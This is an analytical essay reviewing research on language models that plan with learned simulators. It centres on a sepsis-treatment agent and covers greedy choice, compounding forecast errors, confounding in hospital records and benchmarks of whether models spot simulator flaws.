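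A simulator should probably return any warning about a forecast in the same message as the forecast. In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) gave small Qwen2.5 models a program that predicts the subject of a research paper. The models could also request a separate score that flags predictions likely to be wrong. In 83% of cases, the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, made one call, read the prediction and did not request the score. Its answers matched the program's at least 97.6% of the time.

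A more visible warning might not have helped much. Wang and Vemuri estimate that using common warning signs, such as the program's confidence, could recover at most about a third of the accuracy that the model lost by following the program instead of the best alternative. These models are small and dated, and their instructions encouraged them to consult the tool, so stronger models may be less likely to accept the tool's output.

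Extra statistics may not change a model's behaviour either. Karim and Keon gave a running summary of each candidate's readings, with the mean and standard error, to the three models that repeated too much, but their share of repeats changed by at most five percentage points. The interventions that worked in the other studies were more specific. Zhang and colleagues told models which file to use, and Frochte and Schmidt told them what level of error was acceptable.

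For sepsis, the equivalent might be a line stating that the forecasts show no clear difference in lactate between low and very high fluid. Ordinary software could calculate this, so the language model would not have to judge how noisy the forecasts are. Wu and colleagues did not test such a format, and there is still little research on the problem. According to the survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), most methods that use uncertainty to guide tool use help a model decide whether to call a tool, not how to handle errors in what the tool returns.

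## Why models choose what looks best in the short term

The action with the best forecast for the next step may lead to the worst results later. Wu and colleagues believe that untrained language models go wrong with their sepsis simulator mainly by choosing such actions. They have little evidence for this, but experiments in other settings show that language models are often much worse at planning than at forecasting.

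### Greedy choice

A greedy policy picks the action with the highest immediate reward:

a = argmax r(s, a)

where "argmax" means the action that makes the quantity largest. A far-sighted policy also counts what comes afterwards:

a = argmax [r(s, a) + γ·V(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state, γ is the discount factor, and V(s′) is the total reward a good policy would collect from s′ onwards. If the next state is uncertain, the planner averages over the possible next states.

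Suppose a doctor has two treatments to choose from, with these rewards over the next four steps:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive treatment | +6 | −4 | −4 | −4 | −6 |
| Moderate treatment | +3 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +6 |

The aggressive treatment leads 6 to 3 in a one-step forecast, but the moderate one leads 4 to 2 in a two-step forecast and by 12 points over all four steps. With γ = 1, V(s′) in the formula is −12 after the aggressive treatment and +3 after the moderate one.

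Only very heavy discounting of future rewards could justify the aggressive treatment. The two totals are equal when γ is about 0.39. With four-hour steps, a reward one day later would then count for less than half a percent of the same reward now.

A two-step forecast is enough in this example because the harm starts early. If all 12 points were lost at step 4, the aggressive treatment would still score higher in a three-step forecast, 6 to 5. A planner needs either a forecast long enough to include the harm or a good estimate of V.

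Choosing again at every step doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the patient needs a new dose every four hours, and the effects of successive doses add up. The damage from earlier doses is the same whatever the doctor gives next, so the aggressive dose always looks 3 points better than the moderate one, and a greedy policy would choose it every time. From the fourth step onwards, that policy would score −6 per step (6 − 4 − 4 − 4), compared with +6 for repeated moderate doses.

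Greedy choices are often right. When a patient's mean arterial pressure (MAP) is 50, the treatment that raises it fastest may also be the best one for survival. A language model with a one-step simulator can avoid being greedy by using its own medical knowledge to estimate V roughly. For example, it could account for the risk of fluid in the lungs in a patient who has already received several litres of fluid.

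### The overdosing audit

Wu and colleagues describe the main failure of untrained models using the simulator as "a greedy and aggressive treatment strategy". They say the models choose treatments predicted to restore MAP quickly, without accounting for the later risks of too much vasopressor or fluid.

To measure the problem, they sampled 241 stays and checked each for extreme overdosing. Under their rule, a stay counts only if the model chose a top-level vasopressor dose when MAP was already above 95. Four emergency-medicine experts, two doctors and two with medical master's degrees, then checked the failures. Overdosing appeared in 7.1% of stays for o3 (about 17), 7.8% for Gemini-3-Flash (about 19) and 10.3% for GPT-4.1-mini (about 25). The trained SepsisAgent overdosed in only two stays (0.8%). The gap between SepsisAgent and the others is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the differences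 among the three untrained models could be.

Training may not explain the whole gap either. SepsisAgent's prompt includes the guideline rules, and it is unclear whether the untrained models had them in this audit, though o3 probably did not. With the rules, o3 overdosed in 0.24% of its decisions in the main experiment. At that rate, 241 stays of average length, or roughly 2,800 decisions, would include about 7 overdoses, too few to account for overdoses in 17 stays.

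The experts' check supports the claim that these overdoses happened, but it gives little evidence about their cause because the audit has no comparison without the simulator. In the main experiment, overdosing was already common without the simulator, and each model's rate without it was between 76% and 99% of its rate with it. The forecasts therefore don't cause most of these overdoses.

The explanation also doesn't fit the definition of overdosing well. A patient with a MAP above 95 does not have low blood pressure, so a model choosing doses for a quick return to 65 would have stopped well before that point. The explanation works only if the model treats higher pressure as always better. Stating the target of 65 in the prompt would correct that mistake without a longer forecast, and overdosing did fall in all three models when they received the guideline rules.

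The models may instead be repeating the previous dose, since the printed prompts list the patient's earlier treatments. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found that when one option appeared many times in the history of Gemma2 2B, a small Google model, the model chose it up to 96% of the time, however low its reward had been. The 27-billion-parameter version did so only 14% of the time, which makes this tendency less likely in models as capable as o3. Wu and colleagues could test this explanation by counting how many overdoses repeat the previous dose.

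### The published case

Wu and colleagues illustrate the greedy strategy with one patient, for whom they compare SepsisAgent with o3. These are the measurements from the previous 24 hours:

| Hour | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP (mmHg) | 54 | 65 | 60 | 65 | 67 | 81 | 60 |
| Lactate (mmol/L) | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| SOFA score (hidden from the models) | 10 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 8 |

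The patient has received very high doses of fluid from the start, and the vasopressor dose has gone from none to medium to high. At hour 24, MAP has dropped to 60, and increasing treatment further would probably raise it. But lactate is normal, which suggests the tissues are getting enough oxygen, and a day of very high fluid has already made overload a serious risk. According to Wu and colleagues, SepsisAgent avoids overload here, putting long-term survival ahead of the short-term numbers.

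This example illustrates the dilemma reasonably well, but the audit would not have counted it, because no dose meets the definition of overdosing when MAP is 60. Raising the vasopressor would not clearly be short-sighted either, because the guideline rules in the prompts call for vasopressor support when MAP stays below 65 after enough fluid. The models also had to infer the state of the patient's organs, because the SOFA score, which had risen from 6 to 8, was hidden from them.

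Wu and colleagues also plot the total reward for the two agents in this case. The real patient received only one course of treatment, so at least one of the two curves must come from the simulator. SepsisAgent trained in that simulator, so it has an advantage in any comparison scored there.

### A four-hour view

The design of the tool may explain short-sighted choices better than any tendency in the models. In the published trace for the 76-year-old man, each result has the heading "Predicted patient state after 4 hours". Each treatment the agent requests is a single combination of fluid and vasopressor, applied to the patient's present state. The agent therefore cannot simulate 12 hours of very high fluid, or a large dose now followed by a small one later.

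We can estimate how much this leaves out by using the reward that Wu and colleagues chose for training. The reward for a change in lactate is −2·tanh(change), where tanh is a function that levels off at 1, so that large changes don't dominate. Survival is worth 30 points more than death. Breaking the guideline rules subtracts 10 points, but neither of the doses compared here breaks them.

1. With low fluid, the forecast lactate falls from 2.6 to 2.3, which earns 0.58.
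2. With very high fluid, it falls from 2.6 to 1.3, which earns 1.72.
3. The difference is 1.14, which is worth as much as 1.14/30, or 3.8 percentage points, of survival probability.

If we take these forecasts at face value and ignore discounting and changes in SOFA, very high fluid is the better choice only if it raises the man's risk of death by less than about 4 percentage points. The change in his risk of death is the most important number in the decision, and the forecast does not include it. Wu and colleagues say the models follow MAP, but the reward gives no direct credit for raising it. MAP can change the immediate reward through the SOFA score or the guideline penalty, but neither keeps improving as MAP climbs well above the target. A model that keeps trying to raise MAP is therefore maximising something other than the immediate reward, so it is not greedy in the strict sense.

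SepsisAgent's explanations suggest that trained models also focus on the short term. It justified its first order with the four-hour forecast of lactate and MAP. At hour 4 it planned three more simulations, partly with the aim of "avoiding fluid overload", but overload can build up over a day or more, so a four-hour forecast would show little of it. At hour 48 the agent was still ordering very high fluid, which it called appropriate "especially in the early phase of sepsis management", although two days had passed. The simulator then reported that the man was well enough to leave intensive care, so the run contained no evidence against the choice.

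Training had rewarded this agent for survival, so its choices may be more far-sighted than its explanations. A direct test would be to give the same untrained model four-hour forecasts for some patients and one-day forecasts for others. If the short forecasts cause the problem, the model should choose lower doses for patients who are already stable when it sees the longer ones. The driving study by Hu and colleagues offers some support, since its forecasts ran to the end of the day and all eight models improved. But those models also had to compare several plans, which may explain some of the improvement.

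### Good forecasters can be poor planners

A longer forecast helps only if the model can find a good sequence of actions to simulate. *LLM-BabyBench* (Malek, Choukrani and colleagues, 2025) tested forecasting and planning separately in a grid world with walls, doors, keys, balls and boxes. The prompt describes the whole grid in text, including the coordinates of every object and the exact effect of every action, so models don't need to explore or guess the rules.

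In the *Predict* task, the model receives a list of actions and must give the agent's final position and direction. In the *Plan* task, it must write a list of actions that takes the agent to a particular object. A program carries out the list to see whether it works. The 2026 version of the benchmark covers seven models:

| | Predict (%) | Plan (%) | Plan, at least one success in three attempts (%) | Solution length at which half of plans fail |
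|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 98.0 | 74.9 | 95.0 | about 30 actions |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.1 | 77.2 | 85.9 | about 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.7 | 70.9 | 84.7 | about 23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | 31.6 | 48.1 | about 9 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 67.6 | 16.8 | 25.3 | under 7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.7 | 5.1 | 9.4 | under 7 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 54.9 | 6.9 | 14.7 | under 7 |

Every model forecasts better than it plans. GPT-5.4 shows the largest gap among the four strongest, with 81.2% correct forecasts and 31.6% successful plans.

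Planning gets much worse as solutions get longer. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 99.7% of problems that needed at most 10 actions, 48.1% of those that needed 21 to 30, and 22.2% of those that needed more than 30. Its forecasts stayed more accurate, with 77% correct for sequences of 26 actions or more. Kimi-K2.5 got 93% of forecasts of that length right and solved 36.4% of problems that needed more than 30 actions.

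Occasional errors adding up over longer problems don't explain this collapse. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 92.9% of the problems that needed 11 to 15 actions, which would correspond to about one error every 175 actions. At that rate, it would solve about 81% of problems that needed 37 actions, far more than it did.

The written answers of the two Claude models suggest a better explanation. The models work out how far away the target is, propose an L-shaped route, and check the list of objects for anything in the way. If something blocks the route, they shift the route by a row or column, and they accept the first one that looks clear. This method never finds a path that has to begin by moving away from the target. In that respect it resembles a greedy choice, although the models do check the whole route.

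The method also becomes less likely to succeed over longer distances. If one cell in ten is blocked at random, a given 10-cell route is clear about 35% of the time and a 30-cell route about 4% of the time. Shifting the route improves the odds, but they still fall with distance. Two other results fit this explanation. With 120 obstacles in each case, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 48.3% of problems on a large grid and 80.0% on a larger one, where the obstacles were further apart. When the Claude models succeeded, their routes were close to the shortest possible on grids of every size, as a clear L-shaped route would be.

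A third task suggests that models also leave out intermediate steps. In *Decompose*, models list the subgoals of a mission, such as opening a door or picking up a key. When a reliable program could fill in missing subgoals, between 76% and 89% of the models' lists led to success. Without that help, the range was 36% to 72%, and no model succeeded on missions that needed ten or more subgoals. In one mission, GPT-5.4 listed the red door mentioned in the instructions but none of the other doors on the route. The unaided score is a harsh measure because models must also follow some of the program's conventions, such as adding a step to drop an object.

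Models like these already know what each action does, so better forecasts of single actions would help them little. An exact simulator could still help them test complete plans. A model that tested three plans could submit any that worked, so the column for three attempts gives a rough idea of the benefit. Kimi-K2.5 would gain 20 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.6 about 9. Testing plans helps here because the simulator can show whether a plan reaches the object, whereas a four-hour forecast can't show whether a patient survives.

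The comparison between forecasting and planning is imperfect because the two tasks use different levels, and because a model can forecast many action sequences without considering the layout if nothing blocks the way. Such easy sequences can't fully explain the models' accuracy, since 96% of Kimi-K2.5's forecasts and 90% of Claude Opus 4.6's were still correct on levels with a locked door.

The reasoning settings matter more. Malek and colleagues left extended reasoning at its default setting for the four models that offer it, so the results are for plans written in a single pass. With more reasoning, a model might try several routes, notice that they fail and search for a detour. Newer models may also plan further ahead, so the lengths in the table are not limits for language models in general.

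### Experiments on short-sighted choice

In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested greedy choice more directly by keeping the language model the same and changing only how far ahead it looked. They used a knowledge graph, a network of facts in which links such as "directed by" or "born in" connect people, places and works. To find out where a film's director was born, a program must follow a link from the film to the director, then another to the birthplace. A link from the film to its filming location might look promising because the question asks for a place, but it does not lead to the director's birthplace.

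Wang and colleagues built traps of this kind, with first steps that score well immediately but lead away from the answer. They compared four ways of choosing:

- *Single step* takes the link with the best immediate score.
- *Beam search* keeps several partial paths, but still ranks them by the scores of the steps so far.
- *Lookahead* simulates a few steps beyond each option before choosing.
- *FLARE*, their own method, builds a tree of possible paths, by default three steps deep. A language model scores whole paths, and the program uses those scores to rate the first step. It takes only that step and then plans again.

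| | Fell into the trap at the first step (%) | Recovered after a first error (%) | Accuracy on multi-step questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 55.6 | 5.4 | 59.8 |
| Beam search | 71.9 | 11.4 | 63.3 |
| Lookahead | 23.6 | 22.4 | 66.5 |
| FLARE | 17.8 | 29.7 | 71.8 |

The first step largely decided the result. When the researchers forced a correct first step, all the strategies they compared did equally well, and when they forced the trap, all failed. Considering more options without looking further ahead did not prevent the mistake. Beam search chose the trap even more often than single-step choice did, perhaps because it keeps several first steps and the trap is likely to be among them.

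Wang and colleagues also prove that a greedy policy can be arbitrarily bad. For any scoring rule that ranks action a above action b, there is an environment in which a leads to no reward and b leads to a reward of M. The greedy policy earns 0 there, however large M is. Their definition lets the greedy policy see the exact next state before it scores an action, so the result would also apply to a model that has a perfect one-step simulator and relies only on its immediate score.

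The proof concerns the worst case, though, and a similar argument applies to any fixed planning horizon, because the reward can always be one step beyond it. The proof also doesn't show that language models are greedy, because Wang and colleagues assume that step-by-step reasoning amounts to choosing by immediate scores. Their single-step condition makes the program choose that way, but a model that is free to write at length can consider later consequences before it acts. The experiment is better evidence that looking ahead helps than that models can't look ahead by themselves.

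One of the paper's own comparisons supports this more optimistic view. On household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based world, a standard agent succeeded 61.3% of the time, and the same agent with FLARE succeeded 77.8%. A model trained with reinforcement learning that reasoned before acting reached 77.4% without a separate search program. The main experiments also used fairly old language models, including Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o.

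Modern reasoning models write at length, but their moves may still depend mostly on the near future. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) studied models playing four-in-a-row, a two-player board game. The researchers turned each model's written reasoning into a tree of the moves and replies it considered. The models looked fewer moves ahead than human players did. Models that considered more alternatives tended to play better, but once the researchers accounted for this, looking further ahead explained none of the remaining differences in performance.

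The researchers then removed selected paragraphs from the reasoning to see how the chosen move changed. Moves depended mainly on the paragraphs about the next few turns, and much less on those about later turns. This is stronger evidence than the length of the reasoning alone, because removing paragraphs tests which parts affect the choice. The evidence still comes from a single game, and a model may do some of its planning without writing it down.

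Schmied and colleagues studied a different kind of greed, in which a model settles too early on the best option it has found. Their models had 50 presses to collect as much reward as possible from a row of buttons, each of which gave random rewards around its own unknown average. An unfamiliar button may give little reward now, but pressing it provides information that can improve every later choice. In the earlier formula, that benefit is part of V, so a policy that considers only immediate reward ignores it and will explore too little.

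With 10 buttons, the largest model, Gemma2 27B, tried 65% of them on average. With 20 buttons, it tried 45%, although 50 presses is not many for that number of options. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models tried only about a quarter of the 10 buttons.

A model can work out the better choice and still not make it. Schmied and colleagues asked Gemma2 27B to use a standard rule that gives a bonus to buttons with few presses, and to write out the calculation before choosing. Its calculation identified the right button 87% of the time. But even when the calculation was correct, the model pressed the button the rule recommended only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best button among those it had already tried. A model with a sepsis simulator could likewise describe the risk of fluid overload correctly and then order the dose with the best forecast for the next four hours.

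The models chose much better when they didn't have to decide what to explore. Gemma2 27B performed nearly as well as the standard rule after a procedure made it try every button once. These are small models from 2024, and pressing a button has no delayed side effects, but the result suggests that some apparently greedy choices come from missing information about the alternatives. A simulator could supply that information if the model, or a program around it, tested every option before choosing.

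## When the simulator is wrong

Testing every option helps only if the forecasts are accurate enough to rank the options. Language models can fail even with an exact simulator, and a world model adds its own errors, which can accumulate over a rollout. A planner also tends to pick options whose forecasts are too optimistic. A network trained on hospital records can learn the wrong effect of a treatment.

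### Errors that build up

Suppose a world model forecasts each step correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent. The average sepsis stay lasts about 12 steps, so a rollout of that length has a 0.95^12, or about 54%, chance of containing no errors. For 90% of such rollouts to be error-free, the model would need to be about 99.1% accurate per step.

Real errors are rarely independent. If the world model keeps failing on the same unusual patients, the errors cluster in a few rollouts and more than 54% of all rollouts are fully correct. The opposite happens when one error leads to others. A forecast may put the patient in a condition that is rare in the records, and the network must then forecast the next step from a kind of input it was rarely trained on.

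For a measurement such as blood pressure, the size of the error matters more than whether there is one. If errors simply add up, random errors with a standard deviation of 3 mmHg per step partly cancel, and the total error after 12 steps has a standard deviation of 3 × √12, or about 10 mmHg. An error of 3 mmHg in the same direction at every step would instead add up to 36 mmHg. The body's regulation of its own blood pressure would reduce both figures, provided the world model has learned it.

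Planning again after every real step limits the damage from simulator errors, because each new forecast starts from fresh measurements. A doctor using the sepsis simulator at the bedside would have this protection, but the published run for the 76-year-old man doesn't appear to. If each simulated update became the starting point for the next, his condition at hour 48 came from 12 forecasts in a row. His normal lactate at that point is therefore weak evidence that the treatment would have worked on a real patient.

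### Picking the luckiest forecast

Suppose three treatments are equally good, and the simulator's estimate of each one's value has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three is not:

E[max(e1, e2, e3)] = 3 / (2√π) ≈ 0.85

A planner that picks the treatment with the best forecast will therefore overestimate its value by 0.85 on average. Decision analysts call this the *optimizer's curse*. The overestimate grows with the number of options, to 1.54 with 10 and 1.97 with 25, the number of treatments in the sepsis study. For lactate, using the earlier rough estimate of 0.35 for the standard deviation of the noise, the lowest of three forecasts would be about 0.3 mmol/L too low on average, even if all three doses had the same effect.

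If the options are equally good, picking the one with the luckiest forecast does no harm beyond later disappointment. It does harm when some forecasts are less reliable than others. Suppose the standard treatment is worth 0.5 more than each of three unusual ones. The simulator forecasts the standard treatment exactly, but its errors for the unusual treatments have a standard deviation of 1. A single unusual treatment will look better than the standard one 31% of the time. If the planner tests all three, at least one will look better 67% of the time, so testing more options makes a wrong choice more likely.

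Sepsis records could easily create this situation. Doctors rarely give some of the 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, so the network has few examples to learn their effects from.

A planner can correct for the problem by combining each forecast with the average value of such treatments, weighting each by 1/σ² as described earlier. Suppose the true values have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the forecast errors have a standard deviation of 1. The forecast then gets a fifth of the weight, so a treatment whose forecast is 2 points above average is probably only 0.4 points above it. If all the forecasts are equally reliable, the ranking stays the same. Otherwise, the least reliable forecasts move the most toward the average, which removes much of the advantage their larger errors gave them in the ranking.

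The sepsis agent can't make this correction without standard deviations. Averaging repeated simulations would reduce random errors but not the errors the network has learned. A planner that searches widely would therefore still tend to find the treatment whose benefit the network overestimates most.

### What hospital records can teach wrongly

Confounding produces errors of this learned kind. Suppose a hospital treats 200 patients, half of them severely ill, and doctors give the high dose mostly to the severe cases:

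| | High dose: patients | High dose: deaths | Low dose: patients | Low dose: deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80 | 32 (40%) | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| Mild | 20 | 1 (5%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| All | 100 | 33 (33%) | 100 | 18 (18%) |

The high dose reduces deaths in both groups, yet patients who receive it die more often overall. A network that has no data on how ill the patients are will forecast a 33% risk of death with the high dose and 18% with the low one, and a planner that relies on those forecasts will choose the low dose. These are the most accurate forecasts the network could make for these records, so an ordinary accuracy test can't reveal the problem, and more records of the same kind won't fix it.

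A network that receives information about severity can learn the right effect. Wu and colleagues' world model has much of this information, including lactate and organ function. But its four-hour averages can hide a brief collapse in blood pressure, while its vasopressor record keeps the highest rate in each step. If a doctor responds to such a collapse with a large dose, the recorded dose contains information about severity that the averaged blood pressure lacks, and a network trained to forecast accurately is likely to use it.

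Wu and colleagues' world model learns from records of past doctors' treatment choices, and it will return a forecast for any of the 25 treatments, whether or not those records contain enough evidence to support one. Wu and colleagues offer the model as a way to reason about treatments those doctors rarely chose, because policies learned directly from the same records can copy the doctors' habits and provide little information about such alternatives.

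If a simulator makes high doses look less effective than they are, it is hard to say whether a language model would give too little treatment or too much. One model might give too little, while another might aim for a particular blood pressure and give too much because the simulator understates how far each dose would raise it.

### Noisy and perfect forecasts

A wrong forecast does harm only if it changes what the model does. In *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how forecasts affected the choices of Gemma-4-26B-A4B, an open Google model. They used recorded tasks from ALFWorld, the household world mentioned earlier, and ScienceWorld, a text-based world of school science experiments. The model chose actions with no forecast, with noisy forecasts or with perfect ones, and the researchers counted how often its choice exactly matched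 a teacher's. It matched less often with noisy forecasts than with none, and most often with perfect ones.

The result for noisy forecasts is a useful warning, but its size means little because the paper doesn't describe the noise. The gain from perfect forecasts may be partly an artefact. The recordings show what followed the teacher's actions, so a perfect forecast may have described the result of the action that counted as correct, and a forecast such as "You pick up the soap bottle" almost names that action.

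The same paper also tested complete tasks, which avoids this problem. The table shows Gemma's results with a standard agent that reasons briefly before each action. A task counts as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. The paper measured forecasting accuracy separately on recorded tasks, where a forecast counted as correct only if it matched the real result almost word for word.

| Source of forecasts | ALFWorld: exact forecasts (%) | ALFWorld: tasks solved (%) | ScienceWorld: exact forecasts (%) | ScienceWorld: tasks solved (%) |
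|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.9 | – | 44.4 |
| ITP-I, which imagines future steps | 1.5 | 25.4 | 0.4 | 34.4 |
| RAWM-φ, which looks up similar past steps | 20.1 | 22.4 | 14.9 | 43.3 |
| WorldEvolver, the researchers' own system | 52.9 | 24.6 | 51.6 | 46.7 |

ITP-I and RAWM-φ did worse than using no forecasts in 15 of 16 comparisons, which covered two language models, two kinds of agent and two worlds. The largest fall was for GPT-5.4-mini, from 50.0% to 30.6%. Most of the differences are small enough that each could be chance, and the comparisons aren't independent because they share tasks and models, but so many falls are hard to dismiss as chance.

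WorldEvolver's forecasts were far more accurate, yet showing all of them to the agent raised success in four of eight settings and lowered it in the other four. Filtering out low-confidence forecasts increased the number of settings with higher success to six. Accuracy and success were also weakly linked in a further test. WorldEvolver relies on a memory of earlier results, and when Zhang and colleagues kept clearing it, exact forecasts in ScienceWorld fell from 51.6% to 20.7%, while the share of tasks solved fell by about one percentage point. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the agents kept their memory across all five attempts at a task.

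Part of the explanation is that forecasts that passed the filter changed Gemma's planned action only 5% to 17% of the time, depending on the world and the agent. Gemma also saw the real result immediately after acting, which gave it a chance to recover.

A forecast can look good and still be useless. In one published failure, the agent considers taking a soap bottle from a bin, and WorldEvolver forecasts that it will pick the bottle up. The forecast names the right object and place in the right style, but the agent only needed to know whether the command would work, and in the real environment it does nothing.

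### Errors that change the choice

If a simulator's errors for actions A and B are eA and eB, the difference between its two forecasts is

forecast gap = true gap + (eA − eB)

A simulator error that affects actions A and B equally cancels out when they are compared. If A is better than B by g, the ranking reverses only when eB exceeds eA by more than g, where eA and eB are each action's simulated value minus its true value.

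Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) tested how well different measures of error predict plan quality in *Not All Errors Matter*. They used an 8-by-8 grid divided by a wall with one door. An agent has to pick up a key, go through the door and reach a goal within 60 steps. The best route takes 11 to 13 steps.

Twelve numbers describe each situation. Six of them matter: the agent's two coordinates, the key's two coordinates, whether the agent is carrying the key, and whether the door is open. The other six describe distractions, such as a colour that has no effect and an object that jumps about at random.

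Their measure, *decision-relevant prediction error*, compares a ten-step forecast with what really happens:

DRPE = average of (1/H) · Σt Σj wj · (forecast of variable j at step t − its real value)²

H is the number of steps, here 10. The weights wj add up to 1 and are zero for the six distractions. With equal weights on all 12 variables, the same formula gives the total error.

The researchers first weighted each of the six variables that matter by changing that variable alone and measuring how much the value of the situation changed. The agent's horizontal position got the largest weight, 0.29, and the state of the door the smallest, 0.10, but giving all six the same weight worked equally well.

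To control where the errors fell, they took the exact rules and added noise to the important variables, the distractions or both, which gave 48 world models. A search program then planned with each one, looking four steps ahead and using the exact value of the positions it reached. These are five of the 48:

| Noise added to | Total error | Decision-relevant error | Reached the goal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
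| Nothing | 0.020 | 0 | 97 |
| Distractions, moderate | 0.151 | 0 | 97 |
| Distractions, heavy | 1.864 | 0 | 97 |
| Important variables, moderate | 0.059 | 0.077 | 85 |
| Important variables, heavy, and distractions, light | 0.152 | 0.235 | 37 |

The second and last models have almost the same total error, but their success rates differ by 60 percentage points. Over all 48 models and seven trained networks, the rank correlation with success was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for decision-relevant error. (At −1, a higher error would always mean less success, and at 0 the two would be unrelated.)

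Much of this contrast follows from the study's design. The correlation for total error depends on how much harmless noise the researchers added, and with less of it, total error would have looked like a better guide. The search program also reads only the six important variables, so noise in the others can't affect it. But a language model reads every line of a forecast, so a wildly wrong platelet count could distract it even when platelets are irrelevant to the dose.

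Other results depend less on the design. Small errors did no harm because the program rounds positions to the nearest square. Success fell only when the noise was large enough to put the agent or key in the wrong square. Errors in the important variables did more damage when looking further ahead, as one would expect if errors compound with each step.

Whether an error mattered also depended on the task. In a second version of the grid, the colour determined which of two goals was safe and which was a trap. A model with noise in the colour reached the goal 97% of the time in the original task but 82% of the time in the new one, where most of its failures came from walking into the trap. A model with slightly more total error, all of it in another distraction, stayed at 97%. A single accuracy figure for a simulator can't reflect this difference, because the figure is the same whatever the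 task.

Decision-relevant error did not reliably predict success for the seven trained networks, which are the closest to a real world model. The network with the lowest such error, 0.011, reached the goal only 4% of the time. The researchers had trained it on the important variables alone, and its rollouts soon drifted into situations unlike its training data.

Another network, trained separately on random moves, never reached the goal. Random moves rarely pick up the key, so the network hadn't learned what happens when the agent picks it up. Its average error for carrying the key was still lower than that of a network with better training data, because the pickups it got wrong were so rare. In sepsis, a comparable event might be the point at which giving more fluid starts to fill the lungs. A network could forecast ordinary four-hour changes well and still miss that point.

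The measure also requires someone to know in advance which variables matter. When Wang and colleagues tried to estimate this from data, about 40% of the weight went to irrelevant variables and the result was no better than total error. Doctors could list the variables that matter for sepsis, but they would have to choose carefully. In the grid, adding one irrelevant variable weakened the correlation from −0.98 to −0.45 among the 48 noisy models.

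### Four simulators for sepsis

Wu and colleagues provide the only direct evidence on whether a more accurate simulator leads to better sepsis treatment. They trained a separate version of SepsisAgent with each of the four networks they had considered for the world model, and scored all four agents from hospital records:

| World model | Error in patient state | DR | WIS | WPDIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
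| Transformer | 0.292 | 12.06 | 12.10 | 22.10 |
| LSTM | 0.299 | 9.87 | 10.62 | 23.50 |
| GRU, 8 layers | 0.308 | 10.13 | 11.99 | 22.95 |
| GRU, 2 layers | 0.316 | 10.01 | 11.14 | 23.40 |

The most accurate network, the transformer, had the best DR and WIS scores but the lowest WPDIS score. Wu and colleagues conclude that more accurate world models tend to improve DR and WIS, but this depends heavily on the transformer, because the second most accurate network, the LSTM, had the lowest score on both. With only four networks, a random ordering would match the accuracy ranking at least this well three times in eight.

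DR and WIS rank the four agents in the same order, but WPDIS ranks them in reverse, so at least one of these scores must be a poor guide to which agent is best. The transformer's DR score of 12.06 is also hard to believe. By the conversion used earlier, it corresponds to about 10% of patients dying, compared with the 33% who actually died.

The kind of accuracy may matter. The order on DR and WIS exactly matches the order of the networks' accuracy at forecasting ventilator use. It also almost exactly matches the order of their accuracy at ranking patients by risk of death, which makes some sense because survival makes up most of the reward. But comparing four networks on several measures will often produce a match by chance.

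This experiment changed the simulator both during training and when the agent chose treatments, so it can't separate the two effects. It also doesn't show whether o3 or Gemini-3-Flash, which had no training with the simulator, would have chosen better with the transformer's forecasts.

### Can language models tell when a flaw matters?

Every simulator simplifies something, so a model using one has to judge whether a flaw changes the right decision. *SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can do this. The decisions were about computer systems that run language models, such as which machine should handle each request. A model had to choose the fastest of four designs, measured by the time within which 95% of requests finish (or, in some problems, begin to produce an answer).

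The researchers altered one calculation in a simulator of such systems, then looked for pairs of workloads for which the altered simulator recommended the same design. In each pair, the original simulator also recommends that design for one workload, but a different design is faster for the other. A model that always follows or always rejects the altered simulator's recommendation can't get both right.

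One pair involves network connections. In the system, all data leaving a graphics processor (GPU) shares one connection, but the altered simulator gives every pair of processors a connection of its own. This makes a design that moves work to less busy processors look faster than it is, and doesn't affect a design that leaves the work in place:

| | Moving work: altered simulator | Moving work: original simulator | Leaving work in place: both |
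|---|---|---|---|
| First workload | 2.83 s | 3.03 s | 3.47 s |
| Second workload | 1.65 s | 2.06 s | 1.82 s |

On the first workload, the simulator's error of 0.2 seconds is smaller than the apparent lead of more than 0.6 seconds, so moving the work is still the right choice. On the second, the error of 0.4 seconds is larger than the apparent lead of less than 0.2 seconds, so the recommendation is wrong.

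Thirteen models each attempted 29 such pairs three times. They could read the simulator's code, its forecasts and a description of the real system, but they couldn't run anything, and nobody told them that the simulator was flawed. After they chose, a second message asked them to review the choice and name any limitation that mattered. These are some of the final results:

| | Correct when the recommendation was right (%) | Correct when it was wrong (%) | Both correct in a pair (%) |
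|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92 | 99 | 91 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 79 | 93 | 75 |
| Grok 4.7 | 77 | 56 | 43 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 94 | 37 | 37 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82 | 45 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 99 | 18 | 18 |
| Grok 4.5 | 100 | 2 | 2 |

A language model can make this judgement well, as GPT-6 Astra did, at least when the flaw is visible in code. Most of the other models mainly followed the recommendation. Newer models in each family tended to do better, so the weaker results may soon be out of date.

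The models chose better with the flawed simulator than with no simulator. They were correct 49% to 95% of the time with it and 20% to 37% of the time without one, when guessing would give 25%. But the recommendation in this test was right half the time by design, and a simulator in real use could be right more or less often.

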